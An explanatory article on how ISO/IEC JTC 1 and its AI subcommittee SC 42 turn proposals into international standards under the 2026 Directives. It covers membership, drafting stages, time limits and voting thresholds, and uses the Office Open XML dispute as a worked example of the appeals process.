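# How ISO/IEC JTC 1 turns a proposal into an international standard

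## JTC 1, its members and its rules

An international standard is a published document in which specialists from many countries have agreed how to do, describe, measure or test something. Its subject can be as simple as a keyboard layout or as broad as how a company manages its use of artificial intelligence. Two organisations in Geneva publish many of the best-known standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Computing falls to both, so they write their information technology standards together in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 handles artificial intelligence.

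Neither ISO nor IEC belongs to a government. ISO was founded in 1947 and has more than 170 member countries, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*, a web page by iTeh, which sells standards. IEC (2026) counted 167 countries, 229 committees and 23,333 experts in its annual report for 2025.

ISO and IEC cannot make anyone follow a standard. Its use is voluntary unless a law cites it or a contract requires it. *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025), a draft from September 2025, gives examples. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, asked for a revision of the standards for biometric data in electronic passports, and the revised version becomes mandatory from 2030. European legislation refers to a series of standards on the energy and resource efficiency of data centres. Widespread use can also make a standard hard to avoid, even without a law.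 Virtually every credit card in the world follows ISO/IEC 7812, the standard for card numbers, and a card numbered differently would be of little use in shops.

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should normally base their technical regulations on international standards where they exist. Whether a standard counts as international depends on how it was developed, and a WTO committee has set six principles for the process: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and the "development dimension", which concerns the needs of developing countries. ISO/IEC (2026) present their rulebook for technical work, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, as the means of safeguarding these principles.

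### From the two boards down to the drafters

ISO's Technical Management Board and IEC's Standardization Management Board manage the technical work at the highest level but do not write standards themselves. They create technical committees, appoint the chairs, approve what each committee may work on, consider appeals and maintain the Directives. Both boards must agree to create a joint committee such as JTC 1, and one of the two organisations then administers it.

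JTC 1's scope is "Standardization in the field of Information Technology", which includes MPEG-4 video, the SQL database language and radio tags on parcels. In September 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1 counted 24 subcommittees, more than 3,600 published standards and more than 500 in development. Because it has so much work, many of its decisions are about which subcommittee should do what. At its early 2026 meeting in São Paulo, it assigned resource-efficient software to the subcommittee for sustainability and data centres, which is to work closely with the subcommittees for software engineering and AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

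JTC 1 can also create a subcommittee, though the boards must ratify the decision. A new subcommittee needs a national body that is ready to run its secretariat and at least five members that intend to take an active part. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes how SC 42 was founded. JTC 1 passed the resolution at a meeting in Vladivostok, and the two boards considered it in November 2017. ISO's board had comments, and SC 42 adopted resolutions to address them at its first meeting, in April 2018. The boards completed the ratification only after JTC 1 had approved those resolutions.

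SC 42 writes AI standards and gives guidance to other ISO and IEC committees that are developing applications of AI. This second role explains why committees in seemingly unrelated fields have access to its documents. In June 2026, ISO's list of committees with access included those for lifts, cinematography and the control systems of nuclear plants.

A subcommittee chooses its own projects within the scope set by its parent committee. In Berlin in April 2023, for instance, SC 42 agreed to hold ballots on several new work item proposals (NPs, the formal proposals to start a standard), including one for guidance on human oversight of AI systems. It also approved a joint working group with ISO's committee for language and terminology, if that committee agreed.

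Working groups, one level further down, do the drafting. In November 2024, SC 42 had five of its own, with convenors (the people who lead them) from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, plus several joint groups with other committees. A working group's members work by consensus and send recommendations to the committee for decision, since the group cannot adopt anything itself. These groups matter more under the new rules, which ISO (2026) explained in a letter to its members and committees, because every project must now belong to one. Committees have until April 2027 to assign the projects directly under them to a group, and projects without one face cancellation.

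Each committee also has a chair and a secretariat, and a national body provides the secretariat. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariats of both JTC 1 and SC 42. Wael Diab, who chairs SC 42 until the end of 2027, is also American. This gives the United States no formal advantage, because the chair and secretariat must put national positions aside, and the chair has no vote and cannot serve as a national delegate in the same committee. But the chair does take decisions after each round of comments on a draft, so the office probably carries some influence whoever holds it. The 2026 edition encourages, but does not require, secretariats to consider chairs from other countries.

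### Who votes, who drafts and who comments

Only countries vote in JTC 1, not individuals or companies. A national body represents its country in ISO or IEC and chooses how far to take part in each committee. A P-member takes part actively and must vote on every question the committee formally puts to a ballot. An O-member is an observer that receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A national body can also choose not to join a committee. A P-member of JTC 1 does not become a member of SC 42 unless it asks to, and a country can join SC 42 without belonging to JTC 1.

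In September 2025 JTC 1 had 47 participating members (P-members) and 58 observing members (O-members). All of ISO's 170-odd member countries have the right to take an active part, and roughly a quarter do. JTC 1 lists more participation by developing countries among its aims, so it evidently sees room for improvement on the WTO's development principle. For the subcommittee SC 42, ISO listed 31 P-members and 16 O-members in December 2020, when SC 42 had published six standards.

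O-members can vote on the Draft International Standard (DIS), which is the draft for general enquiry, and on the Final Draft International Standard (FDIS), which is the finished text. Both votes are open to every national body, whatever its status in the committee and even if it has never sent anyone to a meeting. The rights and duties under the Directives are as follows.

| Participant | In the committee | On the DIS and FDIS | In a working group |
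|---|---|---|---|
| P-member | Must vote | Must vote | Appoints experts |
| O-member | May comment, no vote | May vote | No experts |
| National body outside the committee | No part | May vote | No experts |
| Category A liaison | May comment, no vote | No vote | Appoints experts |
| Category B liaison | May comment, no vote | No vote | No experts |
| Category C liaison | Observes if invited | No vote | Sends representatives |

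Experts write the text, and JTC 1 has more than 4,500 of them. P-members appoint them, but they act in a personal capacity, so an engineer appointed by the French national body does not speak for France. Experts can therefore agree on a text in the working group and then see their own countries vote against it. The Directives deal with this only by advising experts to keep in close contact with whoever appointed them and to report differences of opinion early. Only registered experts may take part in the work, though a convenor can invite a guest to at most two meetings, after which the guest needs an appointment.

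Liaison organisations are outside bodies with an interest in the subject. Category A organisations contribute to the work of a whole committee, category B organisations are intergovernmental bodies that wish to follow it, and category C organisations help with drafting in one working group. SC 42 had 19 category A liaisons in November 2024, and ISO listed 25 in June 2026, including the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an association that runs AI benchmarks. The European Parliament was one of three in category C.

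Liaison organisations cannot vote, but a category A organisation can propose a new standard, and its experts can lead a project or convene a working group. The organisation's comments should get "the same treatment as comments from National Bodies". An expert from a category A organisation acts in a personal capacity, like a national expert, while a category C representative speaks officially for the organisation. All three categories are open only to non-profit bodies, so an AI company cannot become a liaison itself. Its staff have to take part through a national body or a qualifying association.

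Each country has one vote, whether it has two experts in the working groups or two hundred. Not everyone thinks this is fair. A joint committee needs an extra rule because a country may have one organisation in ISO and a different one in IEC. If both want to take part, the country sends a single delegation and one of the organisations takes administrative responsibility. That organisation circulates the documents at home and coordinates the country's comments and vote. In some countries the two organisations are already closely linked. The masthead of *USNC Current* (2026), published by the U.S. National Committee of the IEC, describes the committee as part of ANSI.

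A P-member can lose its status for persistent inactivity or for failing to vote. It is persistently inactive if it has missed two committee meetings in a row and has no expert in the technical work. The voting requirement covers new proposals, enquiry drafts and texts for final approval. Abstaining counts as taking part, so a national body with no opinion can meet this requirement by abstaining each time. Once the committee's secretariat reports the problem, the chief executive of ISO or IEC sends the member a reminder. If no satisfactory answer comes within four weeks, the P-member automatically becomes an O-member. An inactive member that does answer still becomes an O-member if nothing has changed by the next plenary meeting, or after at least six months.

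This is a mild penalty. The country keeps its vote on the DIS and the FDIS, and it can regain its P-membership on request after 12 months. In the meantime it loses its vote on new proposals and its right to appoint experts, so it can't help choose or draft the standards it later votes on.

### The change of rulebook

For years JTC 1 followed the Directives common to ISO and IEC, with its exceptions in a separate JTC 1 Supplement. ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024) combined the two, with the exceptions inserted where they applied. Other ISO and IEC committees had their own supplements, so there were three variants of largely the same procedure.

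Some of JTC 1's exceptions were small, such as having an "Information Technology Task Force" act in place of the two chief executives. Others affected who made decisions. If two countries offered to run the secretariat of the same subcommittee, JTC 1 chose between them, whereas under the 2026 edition the technical management board decides. The new edition also replaces the Supplement's fast-track procedure for existing standards. Both sets of rules give each country one vote.

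JTC 1 had been giving up its special rules for some time. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, it withdrew six documents with 47 pages of its own guidelines in 2019, and by 2025 it had gone five years without proposing a new procedure just for itself. The merger completed this process, so most of the procedure will be familiar to anyone who knew the old one.

ISO and IEC scheduled the single edition to be published on 1 July 2026 and to take effect on 5 October 2026, and ISO told committees to follow the older rules until it took effect. The new text replaces the 2024 Directives and the ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements, giving the two organisations one common set of procedures for the first time. A few parts start later, chiefly the new system for reviewing published standards, which applies from May 2027.

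Most published AI standards date from before the change. ISO already credited SC 42 with 58 standards in June 2026, and work on them often began years earlier. For example, SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI within an organisation, in October 2020. To check how such a standard was developed, a reader needs the Directives and the Supplement from those years, because some of the rules are different in the 2026 edition.

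## The stages from proposal to publication

Suppose Brazil's national body wants SC 42 to write a standard format for recording where an AI model's training data came from. Under Clause 2 of the 2026 Directives, the idea goes through up to seven stages.

| Stage | Document | Who acts | Time allowed | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | A group within the committee | 24 months | An NP, or cancellation |
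| Proposal | NP | P-members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 | Entry in the work programme |
| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | Working group drafts | No separate limit | Registration of the first CD |
| Committee (the chair can skip it) | Committee draft (CD) | P-members and O-members comment | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Registration of the DIS |
| Enquiry | DIS | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks, or 8 for a revised draft | Registration of the FDIS, or of the text for publication |
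| Approval (not always needed) | FDIS | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | Approval, or return to the committee |
| Publication | International Standard | Central staff | 6 weeks | Publication |

The central staff of ISO and IEC (the "Office of the CEO") register drafts as they move from stage to stage. They send back any DIS or final text that breaks the drafting rules in Part 2 of the Directives.

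### The idea and the proposal

If the idea is still vague, SC 42 can first register it as a preliminary work item. The committee has to agree on a title, a scope and a justification, and assign the item to an existing group. ISO and IEC intend this stage for preparing a proposal or a first draft, and for studying technologies that are too immature to be given target dates. If no proposal follows within 24 months, the item is automatically removed from the work programme. ISO's limit used to be three years.

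Time spent on a preliminary item does not count towards the project's time limit, so a committee can do up to two years of drafting in advance. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a July 2026 blog post by a long-time member of JTC 1's security subcommittee, recommends having a fairly complete draft or firm objectives before registering even the preliminary item. It also warns that this may lead to fewer forward-looking standards in fast-moving fields such as AI, where objectives are often unclear at the start. That worry seems fair, although nothing in Clause 2 stops a committee from registering a cancelled idea again.

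Brazil then submits an NP. Another committee, SC 42's own secretariat, a category A liaison organisation, the technical management board or the chief executive could also do this. The proposal must include:

- a title, a scope and the type of document wanted;
- a list of existing standards and regulations on the subject, and an account of how the new work will avoid duplicating them;
- the groups that the standard will affect, including small businesses, and how it will affect them;
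- outside organisations to involve, and countries with a commercial interest in the subject that are not yet P-members;
- a first draft, or at least an outline;
- a nominated project leader and a working group to do the work;
- an assessment of whether gender is relevant to the subject, which is new in the 2026 edition;
- the purpose of the standard and a business case for it.

The Directives list eleven suggestions for the business case, such as a cost-benefit analysis or an estimate of sales, but proposers do not have to follow the list strictly. A proposal must also explain how it fits the committee's strategic business plan, or why it does not. ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026) told committees that a departure from the plan is no obstacle to approval and may point to an innovation that the next plan should cover. Without this guidance, the requirement could have been a problem for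 AI, where a plan can go out of date within a year or two.

The chair and secretariat check the proposal, which should take no more than two weeks, and the P-members then vote by correspondence for 12 weeks. The chair can shorten the ballot to eight weeks after consulting the secretary, the central staff and the proposer. ISO expects a clear justification for this and does not allow a length in between, such as ten weeks. The Directives give no criteria for choosing between the two lengths.

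To pass, the proposal needs a two-thirds majority, and enough countries must promise to provide experts. If it wins the vote but too few countries promise experts, Brazil has two weeks to request a further four-week ballot to find more. The secretariat has six weeks to report the result of the main ballot. Once approved, the proposal becomes a project with a number, a working group and target dates.

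### Drafting and comments

The committee appoints one project leader, who manages the work until publication and must put national positions aside. It can also appoint a project editor to update the text and keep it within the drafting rules. JTC 1 projects used to have editors but no leaders.

The working group writes working drafts until its experts agree on one. This stage has no time limit of its own, so it can easily delay a project by a year. If the group needs to widen the scope or make significant technical changes, the committee has to approve this by a two-thirds majority.

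The agreed text becomes the first committee draft (CD), and all P-members and O-members of SC 42 have eight weeks to comment on it. The chair can extend this to as much as 16 weeks. Members do not vote on the CD. It is the main opportunity for national bodies to influence the technical content, so they should raise any serious objections at this stage.

Within four weeks of the deadline, the secretariat circulates the comments and proposes either discussing the draft at a meeting, circulating a revised CD or going on to the DIS. If two P-members object to either of the last two options within eight weeks, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting. If the committee does not agree on the draft there, the secretariat sends out another CD within 12 weeks and a new comment period begins.

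There is no limit on the number of rounds, which continue until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus, or until the committee abandons or defers the project. The committee must answer every comment. After consensus, the secretariat has up to 16 weeks to submit the finished text as a DIS.

The chair, working with the secretariat and the project leader or convenor, can also skip the CD stage. Under the older rules, the committee had to make this decision. The convenor or project leader should first check that the experts agree, and the Directives advise against skipping the stage if that could harm consensus or the document's quality. If SC 42's chair skipped it for the Brazilian project, most countries would make their first formal comments on the text during the DIS vote, when changes take more work.

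### The DIS and FDIS votes

National bodies have 12 weeks to vote for or against the DIS, or to abstain. They may attach comments but cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes. JTC 1's former rules included an eight-week translation period before the vote, but Clause 2 of the new edition does not.

The working group then reviews the comments at a meeting and advises the chair, who decides on the next step. If countries have approved the DIS and it needs no technical changes, it goes to publication without an FDIS. If the group wants technical changes, the chair can register the revised text as an FDIS or put it to a second DIS vote of eight weeks. An approved draft can go through only one such extra vote.

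If a DIS fails, the chair can hold an eight-week vote on a revised DIS, return to the committee stage with a revised CD, or turn the text into a draft Technical Specification, which is a less final kind of document. Only the committee can choose the fourth option, which is to cancel the project. Whether the DIS passed or failed, two P-members can again force a meeting if they object to the chair's decision within eight weeks.

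If the project goes forward, the secretariat has 16 weeks from the end of the DIS vote to prepare the final text. The central staff send this out as an FDIS within another 12 weeks, and national bodies have six weeks to vote on it, compared with eight under the former JTC 1 rules. Only obvious editorial errors can now be corrected, and the staff file any technical comments for the next review.

If the FDIS fails, it returns to SC 42, which must consider the technical reasons for the negative votes. The committee can resubmit a modified text as a CD, a DIS or another FDIS, publish a Technical Specification instead, or cancel the project.

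If the FDIS passes, the central staff correct any remaining errors, the secretary and project leader check the text, and the standard comes out within six weeks.

Skipping the FDIS may save only a few weeks, because staff have to prepare and proofread the text either way. ISO's planning chart for the former rules allows 20 weeks for the final steps with an FDIS and 16 weeks without one.

### The 36-month limit

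A project must reach the enquiry stage within 30 months of entering the work programme and the approval stage within 36 months. If it misses either deadline, the central staff cancel it automatically. If the Brazilian project entered the work programme on 1 January 2027, it would need to reach the enquiry stage by 1 July 2029 and the approval stage by 1 January 2030.

The secretariat can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Time spent testing the same method in several laboratories does not count, so a committee can put the project on hold during the tests.

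The limit applies to all work items except preliminary ones, and a project meets it by reaching the approval stage. The Directives reserve the extension for International Standards and their amendments. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* mistakenly describes the limit itself as covering only full International Standards, and expresses uncertainty about whether a project had to be approved or published in time.

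JTC 1's committees previously chose a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months to publication for each new project. The DIS had to be ready 12 months before the end of the track, so a committee had only six months to produce it on the 18-month track and two years on the 36-month track, including any CD round. In ISO's planning chart, translation took about two months of the final year and the DIS ballot took three. Comments and publication work took most of the rest.

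Committees could get one extension of up to nine months. In an example from outside JTC 1, ISO/TC 154's *Nine-months limit date extension for ISO 8601-1* (2026) gave the standard for writing dates and times until 31 July 2027 to reach the DIS stage and until 31 July 2028 to be published.

The new limit is looser for a JTC 1 committee that used to choose the 36-month track, although ISO describes it as stricter. On that track, the Brazilian project would have needed a DIS by 1 January 2029, six months earlier than under the new rule, and publication by 1 January 2030. Now the FDIS can be registered on that day and the standard published up to 24 weeks later. The possible extension is also three months longer. The new limit is stricter for Technical Specifications and Technical Reports, which can no longer get an extension. It is also stricter than the old common text of the Directives, which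 had a cut-off of five years.

The limit also applies to projects that began under the older rules. Projects past 36 months face cancellation from 5 October 2026, according to *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing for the Japanese Standards Association. Projects that already had an extension move automatically to a limit of 36 months plus 12.

*Updated ISO/IEC Directives* predicts two side effects. Standards may be less polished, because committees will have less time to resolve comments. And a country that dislikes a standard may try to delay it past the deadline by drawing the project into contentious or tangential issues. The second risk seems to me only partly real, because the procedure gives such a country limited means of delay. With one ally, it can force a meeting after a CD or a DIS, but nothing more. The rule is also too recent for anyone to know how often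 this will happen.

### The shortest possible time

Voting and comment take 38 weeks in total if the NP, CD, DIS and FDIS each go through one round. The Directives also set maximum periods for the administrative work between these rounds.

| Step | Voting or comment | Maximum handling time |
|---|---|---|
| NP | 12 weeks | 6 weeks to report the result |
| CD | 8 weeks | 4 weeks to compile comments, 16 to submit the DIS |
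| DIS | 12 weeks | 16 weeks to prepare the final text |
| FDIS | 6 weeks | 12 weeks to send it out before the vote |
| Publication | None | 6 weeks |
| Total | 38 weeks | 60 weeks |

The total is 98 weeks, or about 22 and a half months, excluding drafting. A quick secretariat can finish sooner, since the 60 weeks are upper limits. But the total assumes that every draft passes the first time. Another CD after an inconclusive meeting can add 24 weeks: 12 to distribute the new draft, eight for comments and four to compile them.

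The fastest route needs only 20 weeks of ballots, eight for the NP and 12 for the DIS. This requires the chair to shorten the NP ballot and skip the CD, and the DIS to pass without technical changes, which is hard to achieve with a text that countries have not yet commented on. If the working group accepts even one technical comment, an FDIS vote brings the total to at least 26 weeks.

Only part of the 98 weeks counts towards the 36-month limit, which runs from the accepted proposal to the start of the approval stage. One CD round and one DIS round, with full handling times, use 56 of the roughly 156 weeks available, leaving about 100 for the working drafts and any repeated rounds. Committees should not leave the DIS until the last permitted day, because they would then have only 26 weeks for a 12-week vote and up to 16 weeks of work on the final text, which could take 28 weeks in total.

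### Stability dates and revisions

From May 2027, every published standard will have a stability date. The date is a year, and the committee expects the standard to stay unchanged until the end of that year. The committee chooses the date based on how mature the subject is, and prints the proposed date on the cover of the DIS and FDIS. For a first edition, it can be at most five years away. SC 42 could choose a shorter period for a fast-moving subject, and can later bring the date forward.

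At the start of each year, national bodies receive a list of the standards that reach their stability dates that year, so they can consult users in their countries. A working group or the secretariat then recommends whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw each standard, and the committee decides. The committee can confirm a standard any number of times, each time setting a new stability date up to 12 years away.

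Stability dates replace the systematic review, a 20-week ballot that JTC 1 normally held at least every five years. Under that review, a standard used in fewer than five countries was a candidate for withdrawal. The new rules have no such test and allow much longer intervals between reviews once a committee has confirmed a standard, so they depend more on committees to notice when a standard is out of date. The transition also leaves a gap because, according to 濱岡, no new reviews start after 5 October 2026, though those already under way continue.

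A committee can begin a revision before the stability date and without a new NP. In its decision to revise, the committee names the project leader and working group, sets target dates, updates the stability date and states whether the scope will change. Widening the scope requires a two-thirds majority. The committee then calls for experts, and the revision goes through the same stages as a new standard, from the working draft onwards.

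If only part of a standard needs changing, the committee can write an amendment, and the rest of the text is not open for comment. A third amendment must result in a new edition. Work on a revision or an amendment can start as soon as the current project reaches the enquiry stage, so SC 42 could start revising the Brazilian standard before the first edition is published.

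## How consensus is judged and votes are counted

National bodies vote on whether to start a project and, usually a few years later, on whether to publish the result. In between, the committee's chair judges from the comments on each committee draft (CD) whether the members have reached consensus. A draft that the chair considers ready can still fail its vote.

### What consensus means

ISO and IEC take their definition of consensus from Guide 2, their 2004 guide to standards vocabulary. Consensus is general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned remains opposed on a substantial issue. The process must also include an attempt to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus "need not imply unanimity".

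It is hard to decide what counts as an important part of the interests concerned. An interest could be a group of countries, an industry or the people who will have to use the standard. The Directives contain no formula for this, and the committee's leadership decides case by case.

The rules define sustained opposition more precisely. It must have been expressed at a meeting with minutes, be maintained by an important part of the interests concerned, and be incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. An objection in a private email does not qualify, so a national body with a serious problem should raise it at a meeting and check that it appears in the minutes.

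Suppose several countries oppose part of the Brazilian proposal for recording where training data came from, insisting that the format must not require developers to name the owner of every source. The leadership first decides whether these countries are an important part of the interests concerned. If they are not, it records the objection and the work continues. If they are, it must try in good faith to resolve the matter, perhaps by making the owner field optional. But sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", so if an optional field would lose the support of everyone else, the chair can record the objection and send the draft to the DIS vote.

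This gives the leadership a lot of discretion, because the same few people decide whose interests are concerned, whether the opposition is sustained and whether they can resolve it without losing the agreement they already have. Opponents who think the leadership got it wrong can appeal, or their countries can vote against the DIS.

If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised CD, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting can be enough. This is a lower standard than the definition of consensus suggests, because a draft could go forward by 24 votes to 12, and twelve countries would seem to be an important part of almost any set of interests. A chair would be unwise to rely on the two-thirds rule, however, because the same twelve countries could probably defeat the draft at the next stage, where no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative.

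### How SC 42 records objections

Committees also pass resolutions at their meetings, normally by a simple majority of the P-members voting. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions taken under the older rules in Versailles in October 2024. SC 42 passed 21 with no recorded objection or abstention. Nine drew at least one objection, and the list names the countries that objected. The United Kingdom objected to six and the United States to four.

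Resolution 360 had the most objections. It called for a 12-week ballot on a proposed standard for the quality of data that generative AI produces. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, and Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained. The resolution passed, and the eight countries are listed underneath it without their reasons. The United States could not stop it, even though the US national body runs SC 42's secretariat and the chair is American. The four objectors could still vote against the proposal in the ballot.

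### The voting thresholds

The table gives the main thresholds in the 2026 edition, including those for three kinds of document that are not full standards. Technical Specifications (TS) cover subjects that are still developing, Publicly Available Specifications (PAS) meet urgent needs, and Technical Reports (TR) only give information.

| Decision | Who votes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Start a standard or TS (the NP ballot) | P-members | Two-thirds in favour, plus experts from four or five countries |
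| Start a TR, or a PAS that the committee drafts itself | P-members | Simple majority, plus the same number of countries with experts |
| Advance a revised CD when consensus is in doubt | P-members | Two-thirds in favour |
| Approve a DIS or FDIS | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative |
| Publish a TS | P-members | Two-thirds in favour |
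| Publish a PAS or TR | P-members | Simple majority |

Abstentions never count, and no country can vote on behalf of another. If a committee vote is tied, the members have to discuss the question further.

For an NP, at least four P-members must nominate experts if the committee has 16 or fewer P-members, and at least five if it has 17 or more. SC 42 has more than 16, so it needs at least five. Only nominations from countries that voted for the proposal count. A committee can set a higher minimum, or ask the technical management board to accept a lower one if only a few countries have the necessary knowledge. An older ISO guide for consumers gives a simple majority as the test for a new proposal, so the threshold has risen.

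A country that votes against an NP must give a reason, or its vote does not count. The secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good. Approval requires no minimum turnout, so in principle five P-members that voted in favour and each nominated an expert would start a project in SC 42 even if every other P-member abstained.

The DIS and FDIS have the same double test. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. Suppose the Brazilian draft gets these votes at the DIS stage:

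| | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| P-members | 28 | 8 |
| Other national bodies | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 12 |

Of the 36 P-member votes, 28 (77.8%) are in favour, which is above the required two-thirds. But 12 of the 42 total votes (28.6%) are negative, which is over the one-quarter limit, so the draft fails.

Now suppose two of the four negative votes from the other national bodies came without technical comments. Those votes drop out of the count, leaving 10 negative votes out of 40. That is exactly 25%, and the draft passes because the limit is "not more than one-quarter".

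Countries outside the committee can therefore change the outcome of a vote. If only the P-members had voted, 8 of 36 votes would have been negative (22.2%) and the draft would have passed. When nobody else votes, the quarter limit is the stricter of the two rules, since it requires 75% support from the P-members. The two-thirds rule matters mainly when many outsiders vote in favour and so reduce the negative share of the total.

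With margins this small, it matters who decides whether a comment is technical. If a comment's status is unclear, the committee's secretary must contact the national body within two weeks of the end of the ballot. If the two cannot agree, the technical management board takes up the question.

### Appeals

A national body has eight weeks to appeal against a decision. An appeal against SC 42 goes first to JTC 1, then to the technical management board and finally to the governing council or board of ISO or IEC, whose decision is final.

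A P-member can appeal on the ground that a committee broke the rules, but not merely because it lost a close vote. It can also argue that the committee's action, or failure to act, is against the best interests of international trade or of the public, for example in safety, health or the environment. If the appeal concerns an NP, CD, DIS or FDIS, it must also raise a question of principle or show that the text could harm the reputation of ISO or IEC.

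JTC 1 would decide an appeal against SC 42 by correspondence or at a meeting. At the next level, the chief executive has four weeks to pass the appeal to the technical management board, which considers it at its next meeting and invites both sides to argue their case online. At the final level, the decision is due within 12 weeks. Drafting and voting continue during an appeal, up to and including the FDIS vote, so an appeal can delay publication but not the earlier stages.

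### The Office Open XML case

In 2007 and 2008, a dispute over Microsoft's document formats tested the voting rules and the appeals procedure. Office Open XML (OOXML) is the format in which Word, Excel and PowerPoint save their files. Ecma International, an industry association, published it as a standard in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1 under the fast-track procedure, which allowed an existing standard to go straight to a DIS vote. ISO had published a rival, the OpenDocument Format, earlier that year. ISO's approval was likely to help Microsoft win government contracts, according to Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008).

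OOXML failed its first vote, which closed in September 2007. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) reproduces the official result. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with the comments, and countries had until 29 March to change their votes. ISO (2008) then announced that the draft had passed.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Required |
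|---|---|---|---|
| P-member votes in favour | 53% | 75% | At least 66.7% |
| All votes against | 26% | 14% | At most 25% |

The Geneva meeting had far too much to discuss. Countries had sent 3,500 comments, which came to just over 1,000 separate issues after duplicates were removed. South Africa later complained that delegates had discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 proposed responses and had settled the rest by blanket voting. The chief executives of ISO and IEC replied that the delegates had chosen this method themselves, by 29 votes to none with two abstentions. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) contains their memo and the text of the appeals. Both statements can be true, but voting on hundreds of responses without discussing them is a poor way to reconcile conflicting arguments.

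BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) lists the P-members' final votes as 24 in favour, 8 against and 9 abstentions. Ten countries had switched to yes from a no or an abstention. How individual countries reached their decisions matters because if three of the 24 had voted no instead, support would have been 21 out of 32, or 65.6%, and OOXML would have failed.

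The best-documented accusation concerns Sweden. Several Microsoft partners that had taken no part in earlier discussions paid to join the Swedish committee and attended the meeting where it voted 25 to 6 in favour, with three abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). In its blog post *Open XML*, Microsoft admitted that an employee had emailed two partners asking them to take part and mentioning marketing support. The employee withdrew the offer within hours, and Microsoft denied that it had affected the vote. It added that IBM had lobbied against the format, that Google had also joined late, and that the rules allowed late members. The Swedish institute annulled the vote because one participant had voted twice, not because of the accusation against Microsoft, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*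 (2007). Sweden then took no position, so its disputed yes was not included in the first count.

eWeek reported that the chair of Norway's national committee asked ISO in 2008 to suspend the country's yes vote. Without Norway's vote, support would still have been 74%. FFII (2008), a campaign group opposed to OOXML, also accused Microsoft of packing committees in several countries and of winning votes through government ministers.

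Edge (2007) counted eleven changes that countries made to their own voting class just before the first vote. *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (Updegrove, 2007) reports that SC 34, the subcommittee for document formats, also gained 23 members. The OOXML count used the P-members of JTC 1, so membership of SC 34 made no difference to it, but the newcomers did affect SC 34's other work. SC 34's ballots failed if more than half of its P-members did not vote, and by the end of September only 7 of 38 had responded to one ballot. Updegrove, who supported the rival format, blamed the newcomers, but a reader replied that several older members had not voted either.

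The 2026 edition has no such turnout rule for committee votes, so members can no longer block them by not voting. A country can still become a P-member at any time, unless it has recently lost that status, so countries could rush to join before an important vote.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, complaining among other things that the Geneva meeting was too short, that countries had not seen the final text and that large multinationals had dominated the process. The chief executives recommended rejecting all four appeals. They noted that Brazil was not a P-member of JTC 1 and technically had no right to appeal. They answered the complaint that countries had too much to read in too little time by saying that national bodies were responsible for judging this and had done so by voting. This is a weak answer, since a country that has not had time to read a draft cannot judge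 it properly by voting.

Under the rules of the time, the two technical boards first voted on whether the appeals should proceed. Updegrove (2008) published the IEC board's votes in *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals*. Brazil's appeal came closest to proceeding. Eight members voted to drop it, four voted against dropping it and three abstained, which gave exactly the two-thirds needed to drop it, excluding abstentions. Brazil sat on the board and voted on its own appeal. In August 2008 ISO and IEC announced that all four appeals had failed, and the standard was published that November as ISO/IEC 29500. Six national members, including South Africa, responded by questioning ISO's relevance.

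The case damaged confidence in JTC 1's separate rules, although it did not show that the count was wrong and nobody proved that improper pressure decided the result. Sweden's member of the IEC board recommended bringing the rules closer to the common Directives, and full alignment came with the 2026 edition.

### Equal votes and unequal means

Votes count equally, regardless of a country's size or expertise. In the OOXML ballot, Malta's vote counted as much as India's or China's. FFII complained that many of the countries approving the format had "questionable expertise in standardization".

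Equal votes have no obvious replacement. China and India both voted against OOXML in 2008, so a vote weighted by population would have defeated it. Weighting by the size of each economy would have approved it easily, because the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom voted in favour.

Diab, the chair of SC 42, presents "one country one vote" in his slides as the basis of participation. The argument for it is that a standard affects countries that only use a technology as well as those that make it. Countries with many specialists can also influence the text before the vote by sending them to the working groups that write it. The Directives encourage national bodies to abstain if they lack expert input or agreement at home.

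These are good arguments, but the counting rules partly undermine the last one. A no vote counts only if the country gives technical reasons, while a yes vote needs none, so an uninformed yes still counts in full. Asking for a short justification for either vote would be fairer, though some countries would no doubt copy theirs from a company.

South Africa's appeal raised a different problem, the "ability of large multi-national organizations to influence many national bodies". A company with offices in thirty countries can join the discussion in all of them, while a small firm may be able to join in only one. The Directives allow a committee to limit the number of experts from each country or liaison organisation, but that limit does not restrict how many experts come from the same company.

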